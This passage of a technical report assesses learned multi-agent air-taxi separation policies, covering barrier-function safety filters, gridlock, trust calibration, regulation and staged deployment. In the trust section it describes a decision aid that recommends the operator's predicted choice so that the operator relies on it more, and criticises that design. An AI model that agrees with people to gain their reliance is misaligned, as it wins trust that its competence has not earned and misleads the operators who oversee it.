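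Like agent-by-agent verification, individual shields can rule out a collision here only by fixing a convention for which moves each taxi may make. For example, they could allow taxi 1 only the two-cell move and taxi 2 only the one-cell move, but this would remove a safe option that the centralised shield would have allowed.

Researchers have demonstrated these methods mainly on grids with a handful of agents. The shield that El Mqirmi and colleagues used to enforce a verified plan covered three agents. These numbers are small for a corridor, but a shield that handled only the taxis close to the merge might not need to cover many more.

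### Barrier functions and the nearest safe action

Shields need a finite list of states, but positions and speeds vary continuously. For continuous motion, engineers can use a barrier function $B(s)$, which measures how much safety margin remains. It is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside. For the taxi catching up with a slower one,

$$B=d-150-\frac{c^2}{2},$$

where $d$ is the gap in metres and $c$ the closing speed in metres per second. The last term is the distance that the gap will lose while the follower slows down at 1 m/s².

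Let $f(s,a)$ describe how the state changes under action $a$. By the chain rule, the margin changes at the rate $\nabla B(s)\cdot f(s,a)$. The filter allows the margin to shrink, but only in proportion to how much remains:

$$\frac{dB}{dt}\ge-\gamma B\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\nabla B(s)\cdot f(s,a)+\gamma B(s)\ge 0,$$

where $\gamma$ is a positive constant. Multiplying by $e^{\gamma t}$ shows why this is enough:

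$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(e^{\gamma t}B\right)=e^{\gamma t}\left(\frac{dB}{dt}+\gamma B\right)\ge 0\quad\Rightarrow\quad B(t)\ge B(0)\,e^{-\gamma t}.$$

A margin that starts at zero or above can therefore never become negative.

For the follower, the gap changes at the rate $-c$ and the closing speed changes at the rate $a$, the follower's acceleration. The condition becomes $-c-ca+\gamma B\ge0$, or

$$a\le-1+\frac{\gamma B}{c}.$$

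With a closing speed of 20 m/s and $\gamma=0.2$ per second, the limits are:

| Gap | Margin $B$ | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 550 m | 200 m | +1 m/s² |
| 450 m | 100 m | 0 |
| 400 m | 50 m | −0.5 m/s² |
| 350 m | 0 | −1 m/s² |

The restriction tightens gradually, whereas a Simplex switch changes abruptly from the network's action to the backup's. A larger $\gamma$ delays the intervention. With $\gamma=1$, a follower 400 m behind could still speed up at 1.5 m/s².

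The filter then chooses the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed:

$$a_{\text{safe}}=\arg\min_a\|a-a_{\text{policy}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\nabla B(s)\cdot f(s,a)+\gamma B(s)\ge0.$$

If the network outputs an acceleration of 1 m/s² at a gap of 400 m, the filter changes it to −0.5 m/s². At 550 m, it makes no change.

Choi and colleagues calculate $B$ for a pair of air taxis that can both turn and change speed. For each starting state, they compute how close the taxis would come if both manoeuvred to stay as far apart as possible, and subtract the required separation. The calculation took less than an hour on one graphics processor, and the taxis only look up the result in flight.

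Both taxis in a pair solve the same problem and share the correction. Suppose the policies propose +1 m/s² for the follower and 0 for the leader, and the condition requires the follower's acceleration to be at least 0.5 m/s² below the leader's. The smallest total change gives the follower +0.25 m/s² and the leader +0.75 m/s². To calculate this, each taxi needs the other's proposed acceleration, which it must get through communication or from a copy of the other's network.

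The proof also assumes that the condition holds at every instant. In the air-taxi simulations of Choi and colleagues, actions change only once a second. The policies of Brittain and colleagues select an action every 12 seconds, during which a closing speed of 20 m/s would shorten the gap by 240 m. A filter for such a policy must either run much more often than the policy or keep a larger margin.

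### When every pair is safe but three taxis are not

Three taxis fly along one route at 30, 50 and 70 m/s, with the slowest in front and 250 m between neighbours. Each can speed up at 2 m/s² and slow down at 1 m/s², the limits Choi and colleagues used. When two taxis cooperate fully, the one in front speeds up and the one behind slows down, so their closing speed falls by 3 m/s each second. The table shows how close each pair would come if the third taxi were absent.

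| Pair | Closing speed | Gap now | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front and middle | 20 m/s | 250 m | 183 m |
| Middle and rear | 20 m/s | 250 m | 183 m |
| Front and rear | 40 m/s | 500 m | 233 m |

A filter that checks the three taxis in pairs would find no problem, because each pair can stay 150 m apart. But keeping 150 m between neighbours requires at least 300 m between the front and rear taxis, and those two cannot avoid coming within 233 m of each other, so at least one of the two gaps must fall below 150 m.

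The gaps in front of and behind the middle taxi must each shrink by no more than 100 m. Suppose the middle taxi has a constant acceleration $a$. If the front taxi speeds up as much as it can, the front gap shrinks by $200/(2-a)$ metres, so $a$ must be at most 0. If the rear taxi slows down as much as it can, the rear gap shrinks by $200/(1+a)$ metres, so $a$ must be at least 1. No acceleration satisfies both conditions. The taxis are already in a leaky corner, where a filter that deals with the most urgent neighbour only determines which rule is broken.

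Calculating the true safe set for three taxis would remove the problem, but the computation required grows very quickly with the number of taxis. Choi and colleagues describe a pair by five numbers (the relative position in two dimensions, the relative heading and the two speeds), and three taxis need nine. On a grid with 50 points per dimension, the four extra dimensions multiply the number of points by $50^4$, or 6.25 million. If the computing time grew at the same rate, a calculation that takes one hour for two taxis would take about 700 years for three.

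### Training agents to avoid crowded encounters

Choi and colleagues instead train agents to avoid situations where these conflicts can occur. They first calculate a conflict range, the distance beyond which a taxi could stay safe from another whatever the other did. This range is about 1.4 km when the required separation is 670 m. They prove that a taxi has actions that keep it safe if every pair that includes it is in that pair's safe set and at most one neighbour is within the range. The taxi can coordinate with that neighbour while the others stay away.

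During training, an agent receives a penalty when at least two others are inside its conflict range. The penalty grows as they get nearer and as they approach faster. A single neighbour brings no penalty, because the filter can handle a pair. The agents train without the filter for the first half of the steps. Training then adds the filter and gradually increases the required separation from zero to its full value, because a filter that was strict from the start would prevent the agents from exploring enough to learn efficient routes.

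In flight, each agent uses the barrier function to identify its most urgent neighbour, and the filter adjusts the action for that pair. Choi and colleagues compared the method with two others on simulated Crazyflies, which are small quadcopters. DG-PPO learns a barrier function along with its policy, while the exponential barrier method uses a hand-designed formula. All the agents trained in teams of four. The table shows the share of recorded time points at which drones were too close.

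| Method | 4 drones | 8 drones |
|---|---|---|
| DG-PPO | 0.04% | 9.1% |
| Exponential barrier | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Choi and colleagues | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The large difference with eight drones shows that good results in a small team can be a poor guide to a larger one. But the starting positions also changed, from random positions for the four drones to two lines for the eight. Unlike the other two methods, DG-PPO also had to learn without a model of how the drones move.

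Choi and colleagues describe their result with eight drones as guaranteeing "100% safety", but they tested each setting in only 25 episodes. Even if none of those episodes contained a near-collision, the true share of episodes with one could be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence. The mathematical guarantee also covers only each agent's own situation, and the manoeuvres of its neighbours may still conflict with one another.

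The air-taxi simulations show the possible effects of this gap. In one scenario, eight routes merged into a single corridor towards San Francisco. In the other, 16 taxis flew in two corridors that crossed. "No filter" refers only to training, since all three policies appear to have flown with the filter during the tests.

| Training | Travel time, merge | Near-collisions, merge | Travel time, crossing | Near-collisions, crossing |
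|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 676 s | 0.055% | 987 s | 0.058% |
| Filter, no penalty | 618 s | 0.042% | 781 s | 0.129% |
| Filter and penalty | 451 s | 0.021% | 661 s | 0.056% |

Near-collisions still occurred under every policy. The full method shortened travel time by a third in both scenarios, but at the crossing its near-collision percentage was almost the same as for the policy trained without protection. If the percentages are shares of flight time, the full method still reduced the total time spent too close, because the flights were shorter.

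A near-collision here means coming within about 460 m. This is closer to the 500 m that Chen and colleagues use for a loss of well clear than to their 150 m for an NMAC, so an assessor cannot compare these figures with an NMAC rate. The sample is also small. Eight taxis flying for 451 seconds in each of 25 episodes make 25 flight hours, and 0.021% of that is 19 seconds, which could all come from one encounter in which two taxis were too close for ten seconds. Choi and colleagues report no spread between episodes for the air taxis, so the apparent halving at the merge could be due to chance.

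### Gridlock

A filter that keeps agents apart can also stop them from doing their job. Garg and colleagues distinguish safety (nothing bad ever happens) from liveness (something good eventually happens). The barrier condition covers only safety, so two drones can satisfy it while hovering forever on either side of a narrow gap, each blocked by its filter from moving first.

An assessor would see gridlock in travel times and missed waypoints, but the separation record would look perfect. Choi and colleagues found a mild case when they flew three real drones through a shared pair of waypoints. When the drones used a policy trained without the filter but flew with the filter on, it kept one drone away from the first waypoint while others were passing through. That drone had to go round again, and the team took 25.3 seconds, compared with 13.0 seconds for a team trained with the full method.

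For air taxis, such delays can become a safety problem because batteries run down. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier filters mainly check for immediate dangers such as collisions, and proposes also checking whether a command would still let the vehicle complete its remaining checkpoints within its remaining budget. At the merge, an equivalent check could stop the filter from delaying a taxi so long that it no longer had enough charge to land.

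### Agents that rely on the filter

An agent that trains with a filter may never experience the consequences of its own bad decisions. If the filter always slows the taxi down in time, the reward does little to make the network learn to slow down on its own. The policy can look safe in tests while regularly proposing dangerous actions. It then depends completely on the filter, even in three-taxi encounters that the filter cannot resolve.

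The crossing results are consistent with reliance on the filter. The policy trained with the filter but without a penalty had more than twice the near-collision percentage of the policy trained without the filter, and it met several neighbours at once more often. It also had more of these encounters at the merge, but fewer near-collisions there. Choi and colleagues did not test for reliance directly, so other explanations remain possible.

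The obvious remedy is to penalise the agent whenever the filter changes its action. Choi and colleagues compared this with their own penalty, using six drones. With the obvious remedy, drones had several neighbours inside the conflict range 6.9% of the time, compared with 15.1% under their penalty. But the drones reached an average of only 1.74 of their three waypoints, compared with 2.42. An operator who cared most about keeping agents apart might still choose the obvious remedy.

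A direct test is to run the trained policy in simulation with the filter off and compare its failures with those of a policy trained without a filter. If the number of interventions per flight hour is still high at the end of training, the network depends on the filter for separation. An assessor should also record this rate in service, because a rise could be an early sign that conditions have moved away from those in training.

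### Wrong models, late messages and uncooperative neighbours

The barrier condition is only as reliable as its data and motion model. The example of the taxi closing at 20 m/s shows how much each assumption matters. The table gives the gap the follower needs to stay 150 m from the leader, and the sign of trouble an assessor could look for in recorded flights.

| Condition | Gap needed | Sign in the flight records |
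|---|---|---|
| Everything as assumed | 350 m | None |
| The follower slows at 0.8 m/s² instead of 1 | 400 m | Speed changes are smaller than commanded |
| The leader's position is 3 seconds old | 410 m | Messages have old time stamps |
| The leader slows from 40 to 30 m/s as fast as it can | 550 m | The leader departs from the shared solution |
| All three together | 753 m | All of these |

The combined figure is larger than the 660 m found by adding the separate increases, because a follower that brakes weakly also spends longer closing in on a leader that has slowed down. A filter designed for all three problems would need more than twice the original gap, which would reduce how many taxis the corridor can carry and cause more unnecessary interventions.

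If messages stop altogether, the follower grows less certain about the leader every second and has to assume the leader will behave in the worst way physically possible. Choi and colleagues did not examine limits on communication range, and their real drones got positions from a laboratory motion-capture system instead of their own sensors. An assessor can therefore learn little from those experiments about how well the filter works with poor data.

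Uncooperative neighbours are dangerous because the shared solution gives each taxi only part of the correction. In the earlier example, the follower's policy outputs +1 m/s² and the leader's outputs 0. At a gap of 350 m, the follower has to brake fully if the leader does nothing. Under the shared solution, the follower holds its speed while the leader accelerates at 1 m/s². If the leader belongs to a company whose taxis do not follow the scheme, the leader does not accelerate, the follower does not brake, and the gap becomes too small.

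Choi and colleagues give a second version of the filter for this case. It chooses an action that satisfies the barrier condition even if the neighbour makes the worst possible move:

$$\min_{a^{(j)}}\ \nabla B\cdot f\big(s,a^{(i)},a^{(j)}\big)+\gamma B\ge0.$$

The barrier function must also assume that any neighbour could be an attacker, so the safe set is smaller. This version needs no agreement between companies, but in dense traffic there may be no action that is safe against all neighbours at once.

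### Learned barrier functions

Choi and colleagues can compute their barrier function exactly because a simple model describes two taxis well. For more complicated vehicles, or for groups, researchers train a neural network to act as $B$. The training penalises the network when it gives an unsafe state a positive value, gives a safe state a negative one, or breaks the barrier condition at a sampled state. Researchers usually train the network together with a policy meant to satisfy that condition.

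Learned barriers can handle much larger teams than exact calculation can. In *GCBF+* (2025), Songyuan Zhang, Oswin So and colleagues use a network that takes only an agent's neighbours as input, so it works for any number of agents. They prove that one valid barrier function of this kind keeps a team of any size safe, and they tested learned ones in simulations with up to 1,024 agents. The proof applies to a learned function only if it satisfies the barrier condition everywhere it is supposed to.

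Training does not ensure this. A network can meet the condition at every sampled state and break it between them. Garg and colleagues therefore credit learned barriers with a guarantee in theory but not in practice. To close the gap, an assessor would have to prove that

$$\max_a\ \nabla B(s)\cdot f(s,a)+\gamma B(s)\ge0\quad\text{for every } s \text{ with } B(s)\ge0.$$

The tools for checking networks before deployment can search for a state that breaks this condition. This is harder than checking a single decision because it involves the network's slope as well as its output, and the motion of all nearby agents. An assessor who finds a violation can add that state to the training data and repeat the search, but this process is not guaranteed to produce a valid barrier.

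Random testing takes less computation but gives a weaker result. If 100,000 randomly chosen states contain no violation, the assessor can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.003% of states in the sampled region break the condition. However, flights do not visit states at random. If a policy saves time by flying close to the boundary of the safe set, much of the flight may be in states where the learned barrier is least accurate.

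In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with MAF-Net for Safe Trajectory Planning*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also use a learned filter, in simulations of aircraft that must fly around moving thunderstorms. The filter is a neural network trained in advance to sort headings, in twelve 30° sectors, into unsafe ones, safe ones that lead towards the exit, and safe ones that do not. It replaces an unsafe heading with a safe one. The method achieved more than 99% safe separation, compared with 82% for the best existing method they tested, and handled up to 45 aircraft.

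This is many more aircraft than in the experiments of Choi and colleagues, but the result is a measured success rate without a proof. The filter can misclassify a heading, just as a policy can choose a bad one. Pang and colleagues also train the policy on the filtered actions, so an assessor would want to see how the policy behaves with the filter off. An operator could treat the policy and its learned filter as the unverified controller in a Simplex architecture and place a verified backup behind both. The filter would then reduce how often the backup had to act, and the proof would not depend on the filter.

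## Deciding whether to deploy

Automated air taxis would still have people in charge. A supervisor at the merge could hold departures, lower the traffic limit or take the learned policy out of service. If the supervisor misses a problem, or interferes when nothing is wrong, the risk in service will differ from the risk in the tests. An assessor therefore needs to know how people judge a system whose performance varies.

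### How trust follows performance

*Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024) studied this with 80 people and a simple computer game. Players had 20 seconds to count the circles with odd-coloured centres in a hidden 7 × 7 grid, while a software agent searched the same grid. The agent then reported all, half or a fifth of the odd circles it had crossed, and the player rated their trust in it from 1 to 9. Everyone played 63 rounds. The agent's reporting rate changed from round to round for one group and stayed the same for 21 rounds at a time for the other.

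The table shows average trust on a scale where 0 is a player's own lowest rating and 1 their highest.

| Share of finds reported | Rate changed between rounds | Rate stayed the same for 21 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.53 | 0.57 |

Trust rose with performance by similar amounts in both groups, but the reporting rate explained only about a fifth of the variation in individual ratings. Earlier rounds also mattered. When Dekarske and colleagues added them to their statistical model, its typical error in predicting average trust fell by 31% for the changing agents and 23% for the steady ones. This gain hardly carried over between groups. Compared with the simple model, the model fitted to steady agents was only 3% better at predicting trust in changing agents, and the model fitted to changing agents was 8% worse at predicting trust in steady ones.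 A company that has studied how supervisors react to a steady system has therefore learned little about how they will react to a fluctuating one.

These ratings measure trust, which is an attitude. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving the automation switched on, and an overworked supervisor may rely on a system they distrust. Dekarske and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment on reliance by Desai and colleagues, in which people drove a remote-controlled car and could choose how much autonomy to give it. They gave it less when it became less reliable. People also differ, so an average may describe few actual supervisors. Another driving study that Dekarske and colleagues cite sorted its participants into "skeptical" and "confident" groups.

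### Trust that matches the risk

High trust is useful only while the system is reliable. Trust is calibrated if it is high when the system is reliable and low when it is not. Calibration is difficult when the risk level fluctuates, because people learn from past encounters and conditions may have changed since.

Heintzman and Williams (2021), in *A Predictive Autonomous Decision Aid for Calibrating Human-Autonomy Reliance*, use a model of this learning in which a person's belief $B$ moves part of the way towards the system's true capability $C$ after each interaction:

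$$B_n=B_{n-1}+b\,(C_{n-1}-B_{n-1}).$$

Suppose the taxis resolve 95% of conflicts in light traffic and 50% in dense traffic, the supervisor intervenes only when $B$ falls below 0.7, and $b=0.1$. If traffic turns dense when $B=0.95$, $B$ stays above 0.7 for seven more encounters. If traffic thins out again after $B$ has fallen to 0.5, the supervisor keeps intervening until the taxis have had six encounters in light traffic. Trust learned this way lags behind the taxis' performance, so it is too high after every deterioration and too low after every recovery. A supervisor whose trust is always high would avoid the needless interventions but would never react to dense traffic.

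Experience is an even poorer guide to collisions. Chen and colleagues estimate one collision in about 150,000 flight hours with seven taxis per window and one in about 4,300 with ten. At the limit of ten, if every window were full and each flight took ten minutes, about 30 taxis would be in the air at once and a collision would occur about once every 140 hours of operation. A supervisor could therefore work for weeks at that limit without seeing one. The number of taxis due in the next window is a much better basis for trust, because the supervisor can see it before anything goes wrong. A traffic limit also removes most of the fluctuation, as the limit of seven did in the tests.

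Designers can also make operators rely on a system more without improving it. Heintzman and Williams built software that advises an operator on which search-and-rescue task to assign next. It predicts what the operator would choose without advice, with about 83% accuracy. When the operator seems unlikely to take advice, it recommends the predicted choice, because people tend to think better of an adviser who agrees with them. This improved results with simulated operators based on the choices of 926 people in gambling games. But agreeing with the operator doesn't show that the software is competent, and Heintzman and Williams left reducing excessive reliance to future work. A supervisor's display at the merge should not use this technique.

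### What authorities ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules for AI in aviation. In a conference paper, EASA (2026) warns that people may trust AI too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. EASA classifies AI systems by the human's role, with Level 1 systems assisting a person and Level 2 systems acting under human oversight. Level 3 systems may act with little or no human intervention in real time. Air taxis that choose their own speeds every few seconds would probably be at Level 3, since one supervisor could not check each decision.

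EASA published its first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act. They cover Levels 1 and 2. According to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*, they apply to data-driven systems "including supervised and unsupervised machine learning", with no mention of reinforcement learning. Public comments closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA still had to respond to the comments, and that a second proposal would apply the rules to individual areas of aviation.

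A separate document, the third issue of EASA's concept paper on AI, covers reinforcement learning and Level 3. EASA (2026) released it in June for comment by 12 August. A concept paper is guidance on where regulation is heading, so a company cannot certify a system against it. EASA does have this kind of application in mind, though. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists conflict detection and resolution among the uses of AI in air traffic management, and conflict management among its uses for drone traffic.

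mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the concept paper, explains the reasoning behind it. EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learned system, so the developer must declare the conditions it can handle and keep it within them. For Level 3, an independent oversight system may take over the role of a watchful human, which resembles the monitor in runtime assurance. EASA would also reward a system that makes flying safer overall with a less demanding assurance level, but never where a failure would be catastrophic. A policy that keeps passenger aircraft apart would probably not qualify.

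For early talks with a developer, EASA suggests that authorities ask:

- What are the boundaries of the intended operating conditions?
- Does the evidence cover normal, abnormal and extreme cases?
- How will the operator detect falling performance and drifting data after deployment?
- Who is responsible for a decision when the automation makes it?

These are good questions for the merge, but none is about how several learned systems affect one another. EASA lists model updates as a source of risk and expects developers to control which version is in use. This suits a frozen network that the operator occasionally replaces, but it is not a method for approving networks that keep learning in flight.

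Engineers also lack a finished technical standard. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, are developing one for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324. Their presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) scheduled publication for June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December. A separate analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027. None of the titles of the group's eight listed documents mentions teams of agents or learning after approval.

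In the United States, the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. It gives general principles and a plan for developing assurance methods, but no specific method for reinforcement learning or for teams of agents.

Safety-case research is further ahead on reinforcement learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the AMLAS method as AMLAS-RL. Developers alternate between changing the training and testing the result, so they build the safety argument in repeated cycles too. The worked example is a single wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without a collision. A team could use the same structure for each taxi's policy, but would have to add an argument about the joint policy.

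### What is already flying

Without a finished standard, an authority might look for a precedent, most obviously in drone swarms. In *Shield AI, ST Engineering join forces on fine-tuning drone swarms*, Gosselin-Malo (2026) reports that V-BAT drones with Shield AI's Hivemind software have made about 200 flights in Ukraine, including training flights. Shield AI also says the drones identified more than 200 Russian targets in 2025.

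The software replans routes and helps the drone navigate when satellite signals are jammed. The article doesn't indicate that Shield AI trained several drones together, or that the drones flown in Ukraine coordinated with one another. Swarm coordination appears only as a plan, in an agreement Shield AI signed with the Singaporean company ST Engineering in February 2026. The article reports the number of targets found, which measures military usefulness, but gives no accident rate.

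Gosselin-Malo also reports that Singapore's armed forces flew more than 100 drones for 560 hours during an exercise in Australia. Even if all of those drones had used learned policies and none had collided, the record would show with 95% confidence only that the collision rate is below 535 per 100,000 flight hours. The US Air Force is at an earlier stage. *US Air Force seeks ‘rapidly deployable’ drone swarms for base security* (Peck, 2026) describes a search for AI-controlled swarms, which is evidence only of demand.

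Air traffic control is a closer parallel. Assurance Platform's *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* presents a safety-case study of an agent that learns in a simulator to keep aircraft separated. In the trial it describes, the developers freeze the policy and feed it live traffic data, and the agent never communicates directly with pilots. This is a sensible way to limit the consequences of a bad decision, but a case study does not establish that the trial took place. The study also concerns a single agent that sees the aircraft in a sector, so the problem of separate taxis adapting to each other does not arise.

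None of these examples gives an authority a service record for policies that agents learned together. The evidence for the learned separation policies at the merge still comes from simulation, and the evidence for comparable safety filters comes from laboratory flights with a few small drones.

### Comparing the evidence

An assessor must therefore combine tests, proofs and runtime protection. The table compares them using the studies already described.

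| | Tests of predictable behaviour | Formal verification | Runtime assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it shows | Average risk in the tested conditions | What a mathematical model of the system can or cannot do | That a guard keeps the aircraft in a safe set, whatever the network outputs |
| Main assumptions | Service resembles the tests, and partners keep to the same conventions | The model matches the aircraft and their networks | Data and motion model are accurate, and neighbours behave as the guard expects |
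| Largest team | 500 aircraft in simulation | 2 aircraft for the networks themselves; 7 drones for decision trees checked in pairs | Exact calculation for 2 aircraft; tests with 16 taxis, or 1,024 agents with learned barriers |
| Cost | About four hours of training, then cheap simulated runs | 32 minutes for two aircraft within narrow speed limits; almost four hours for seven drones | Under an hour of calculation for a pair, plus delays from interventions in flight |
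| What it misses | Rare failures, new partners, errors in the simulator | Anything left out of the model | Conflicts among three or more aircraft, gridlock, faults in shared data |

The team sizes are hard to compare directly because the simulation of five hundred aircraft produced a measured rate, while the proof for two aircraft covers every state within the stated limits.

### Which evidence should carry the most weight

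Hobbs and colleagues make the best case for runtime assurance. The proof covers only a small guard, and it still holds after the network is retrained. ASTM already has a standard for this design, so it is the most practical option for a company that wants approval soon.

At the merge, such a guard would have to prevent nearly all NMACs. Without the assumed backup, the estimated rate for the learned policy at seven taxis per window is 132 collisions per 100,000 flight hours. To reach the target of 0.94, the guard could let through only one in 140 of the NMACs that would otherwise occur, and to match the rate of mid-air collisions in US general aviation, only one in about 5,300. A backup that can climb or descend lets through one in 200 in encounters between two aircraft, while one that can only change speed lets through 44%. A taxi confined to its route and altitude therefore can't rely mainly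 on its guard.

Bak and Tran's backward search found a failure at a speed where 150 million random simulations had found none. This result supports requiring proof before flight, as do the arguments of Butler and Finelli, and of Littlewood and Strigini, about the limits of testing.

No existing method can prove that seven taxis with their own networks stay apart, so strictly requiring proof would rule out every learned policy for the merge. Supporters of this requirement could reasonably argue that a system nobody can verify should not carry passengers, but an authority must compare the learned policy with the alternatives. The rule-based controller is far easier to understand but had more than 100 times the estimated risk at seven taxis per window. An authority can still require proof for the parts that are small enough to verify, such as the monitor, the switch, the filter for a pair of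 taxis and the priority rule.

Chen and colleagues rely on statistical evidence within a traffic limit, which doesn't require understanding the network. EASA's idea of a declared operating domain is similar. But the measured risk depends on the simulator, the conversion factors and the partners in the tests. Tight limits help with the simulator, because it has to be accurate in fewer situations, but they don't address the risk from a second company that uses a different convention.

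Safety at the merge should depend mainly on the traffic limit, with a verified guard as backup. The limit reduces encounters between three taxis, which a filter that handles taxis in pairs cannot resolve. The guard protects against the rare bad decisions that tests are likely to miss. However, one false position broadcast could still cause errors in the scheduler, the policy and the guard at the same time. Giving the guard its own sensor would do more to make it independent than another proof about its software.

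### What a traffic limit costs

A limit makes taxis wait on the ground but saves them time in the air. The table adds the two average delays that Chen and colleagues reported, in seconds per flight, with ground delay first. Each limit is the highest at which that method met the 0.94 target.

| Method | High demand | Medium demand | Low demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy, no limit | 29 + 71 = 100 | 9 + 78 = 87 | 4 + 26 = 30 |
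| Learned policy, 7 per window | 158 + 31 = 189 | 74 + 33 = 107 | 20 + 22 = 42 |
| Rule-based controller, 4 per window | 505 + 15 = 520 | 406 + 24 = 430 | 293 + 19 = 312 |
| No controller, 1 per window | 2,566 + 0 = 2,566 | 2,581 + 0 = 2,581 | 2,444 + 0 = 2,444 |

At high demand, the limit of seven delays the average flight by 89 seconds and cuts the estimated collision risk by a factor of almost 300. At low demand, it delays the average flight by 12 seconds and cuts the estimated risk by a factor of 60.

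The learned policy's advantage over the rule-based controller comes entirely from the higher limit. The scheduler calculates ground delays from planned flying times before departure, so taxis under the learned policy would also wait about 505 seconds if the limit were four.

These delays are for a short peak. At high demand, a taxi is due to leave on one of the three routes every 10 seconds on average, so the 30 flights in a run cover only about five minutes. About 20 taxis per window are due to use the busier junction, which admits seven. If the peak lasted an hour, clearing its 360 flights would take almost three hours, and the average wait would be about 55 minutes. An operator would have to turn most of those passengers away when they tried to book.

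### Choosing a limit

Seven is the highest limit that met the target, and at eight the estimated risk was 5.6 times higher. A schedule that plans for seven taxis therefore has no room for an extra one. The policy's speed changes shift some arrivals from one window to another, which Chen and colleagues identify as a weakness of their scheduler. Wind or late boarding could also bring an eighth taxi into a full window. Planning for six would keep the number within the limit if one unexpected taxi arrived.

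Chen and colleagues give no delays for the learned policy at limits below seven, but a simple calculation gives an idea of the cost. Number the flights $k$ from 0 to 29, assume they are due exactly 10 seconds apart, and fill each 200-second window up to the limit $C$. Flight $k$ then waits

$$w_k=\max\left(0,\ 200\left\lfloor\frac{k}{C}\right\rfloor-10k\right)\ \text{seconds},$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding down.

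| Limit | Calculated average wait | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,755 s | 2,566 s |
| 3 | 756 s | |
| 4 | 510 s | 505 s |
| 5 | 358 s | |
| 6 | 260 s | |
| 7 | 195 s | 158 s |

The calculation is within a quarter of the reported figures. It suggests that, compared with a limit of seven, a limit of six adds about one minute and a limit of five adds almost three. The tests cannot distinguish between the risks at five, six and seven, so lowering the limit to five would add room for error but has not been shown to reduce the average risk. Six is a reasonable choice for the target of 0.94.

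That target is too lenient for collisions alone, though, and the backup's effect is an assumption. With a target of 0.025, the limit would have to be three, and taxis would wait more than 12 minutes for a ten-minute flight. If the backup could only change speed, the estimate at six would be about 62 collisions per 100,000 hours. On this evidence, an authority should refuse passenger flights for now and approve a trial in stages:

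1. The learned policy receives live data while another method controls the traffic. mefby reports that EASA's concept paper allows for such "shadow operations". They can reveal strange advice and bad data, but not how the taxis would respond to each other, because nobody follows the advice.
2. Cargo taxis without people on board fly under the learned policy, with at most three per window and a guard that can make them climb or descend.
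3. If the records match the forecasts, the operator raises the limit for cargo flights one taxi at a time, up to six.
4. Passengers fly only after the authority has set a target for collisions alone and the measured performance of the guard meets it.

### Monitoring and withdrawal

The operator can monitor how often the guard intervenes, since collisions are too rare to monitor. At a limit of six, the published estimate corresponds to 28 NMACs per 100 flight hours without a guard. If the guard intervened once for each of these and encounters occurred independently, an alarm set at 45 interventions in 100 hours would go off by chance in about one in 500 such periods. If the underlying rate doubled, it would go off in 94% of them. A real guard would act earlier and more often, so the operator would have to measure the normal rate during the cargo trial.

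The operator can also use the trial to check the backup factor, on which the whole estimate depends. If the guard lets through one NMAC in 200, about one NMAC should occur every 710 flight hours. If the guard lets through one in 25, the international limit for collision avoidance systems, eight should occur in the same time. The probability of four or more in 710 hours is 2% in the first case and 96% in the second. The trial could therefore reveal a weak guard within a few hundred flight hours, whereas demonstrating directly that the system meets the collision target would take 319,000.

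Fixed triggers also spare the supervisor from having to rely on a general feeling of trust. For a limit of six, they could be:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Forecast of more than six taxis in a window | Hold departures until the forecast falls |
| 45 interventions in 100 flight hours | Lower the limit to three and look for the cause |
| Any NMAC | Investigate it and replay it in simulation |
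| Four NMACs in 710 flight hours | Withdraw the policy, because the guard is weaker than assumed |
| Any collision, or a guard that fails to act | Withdraw the policy at once |
| New network weights | Repeat the risk tests, partner tests and failure search |
| New sensors, radio links or aircraft performance | Verify the guard again as well |
| Another company joins or updates its policy | Repeat the partner tests before the change takes effect |

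The last trigger requires an agreement between the companies, since neither can see when the other retrains. The authority could make advance notice of updates a condition of using the corridor.

Each approval should apply to one frozen set of weights. Before an update, the operator would test the old and new versions on the same simulated schedules and pair the new version with every other version still in use. It would be easy to do more than the 30 runs used in the published tests. If the old and new versions follow different conventions, the whole fleet should change over between flying days, because a gradual update would pair aircraft that follow different conventions.

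Withdrawing the learned policy also needs a plan, because switching straight to the rule-based controller could increase the risk of collision. With six taxis per window, that controller's estimated risk is 43 collisions per 100,000 hours, about 60 times that of the learned policy. It meets the target only at four taxis per window. Unless the learned policy is clearly giving dangerous commands, the supervisor should first stop departures and let the taxis already in the air finish their flights with the guard on, which would take about ten minutes. Flights could then resume under the rule-based controller, with four taxis per window.
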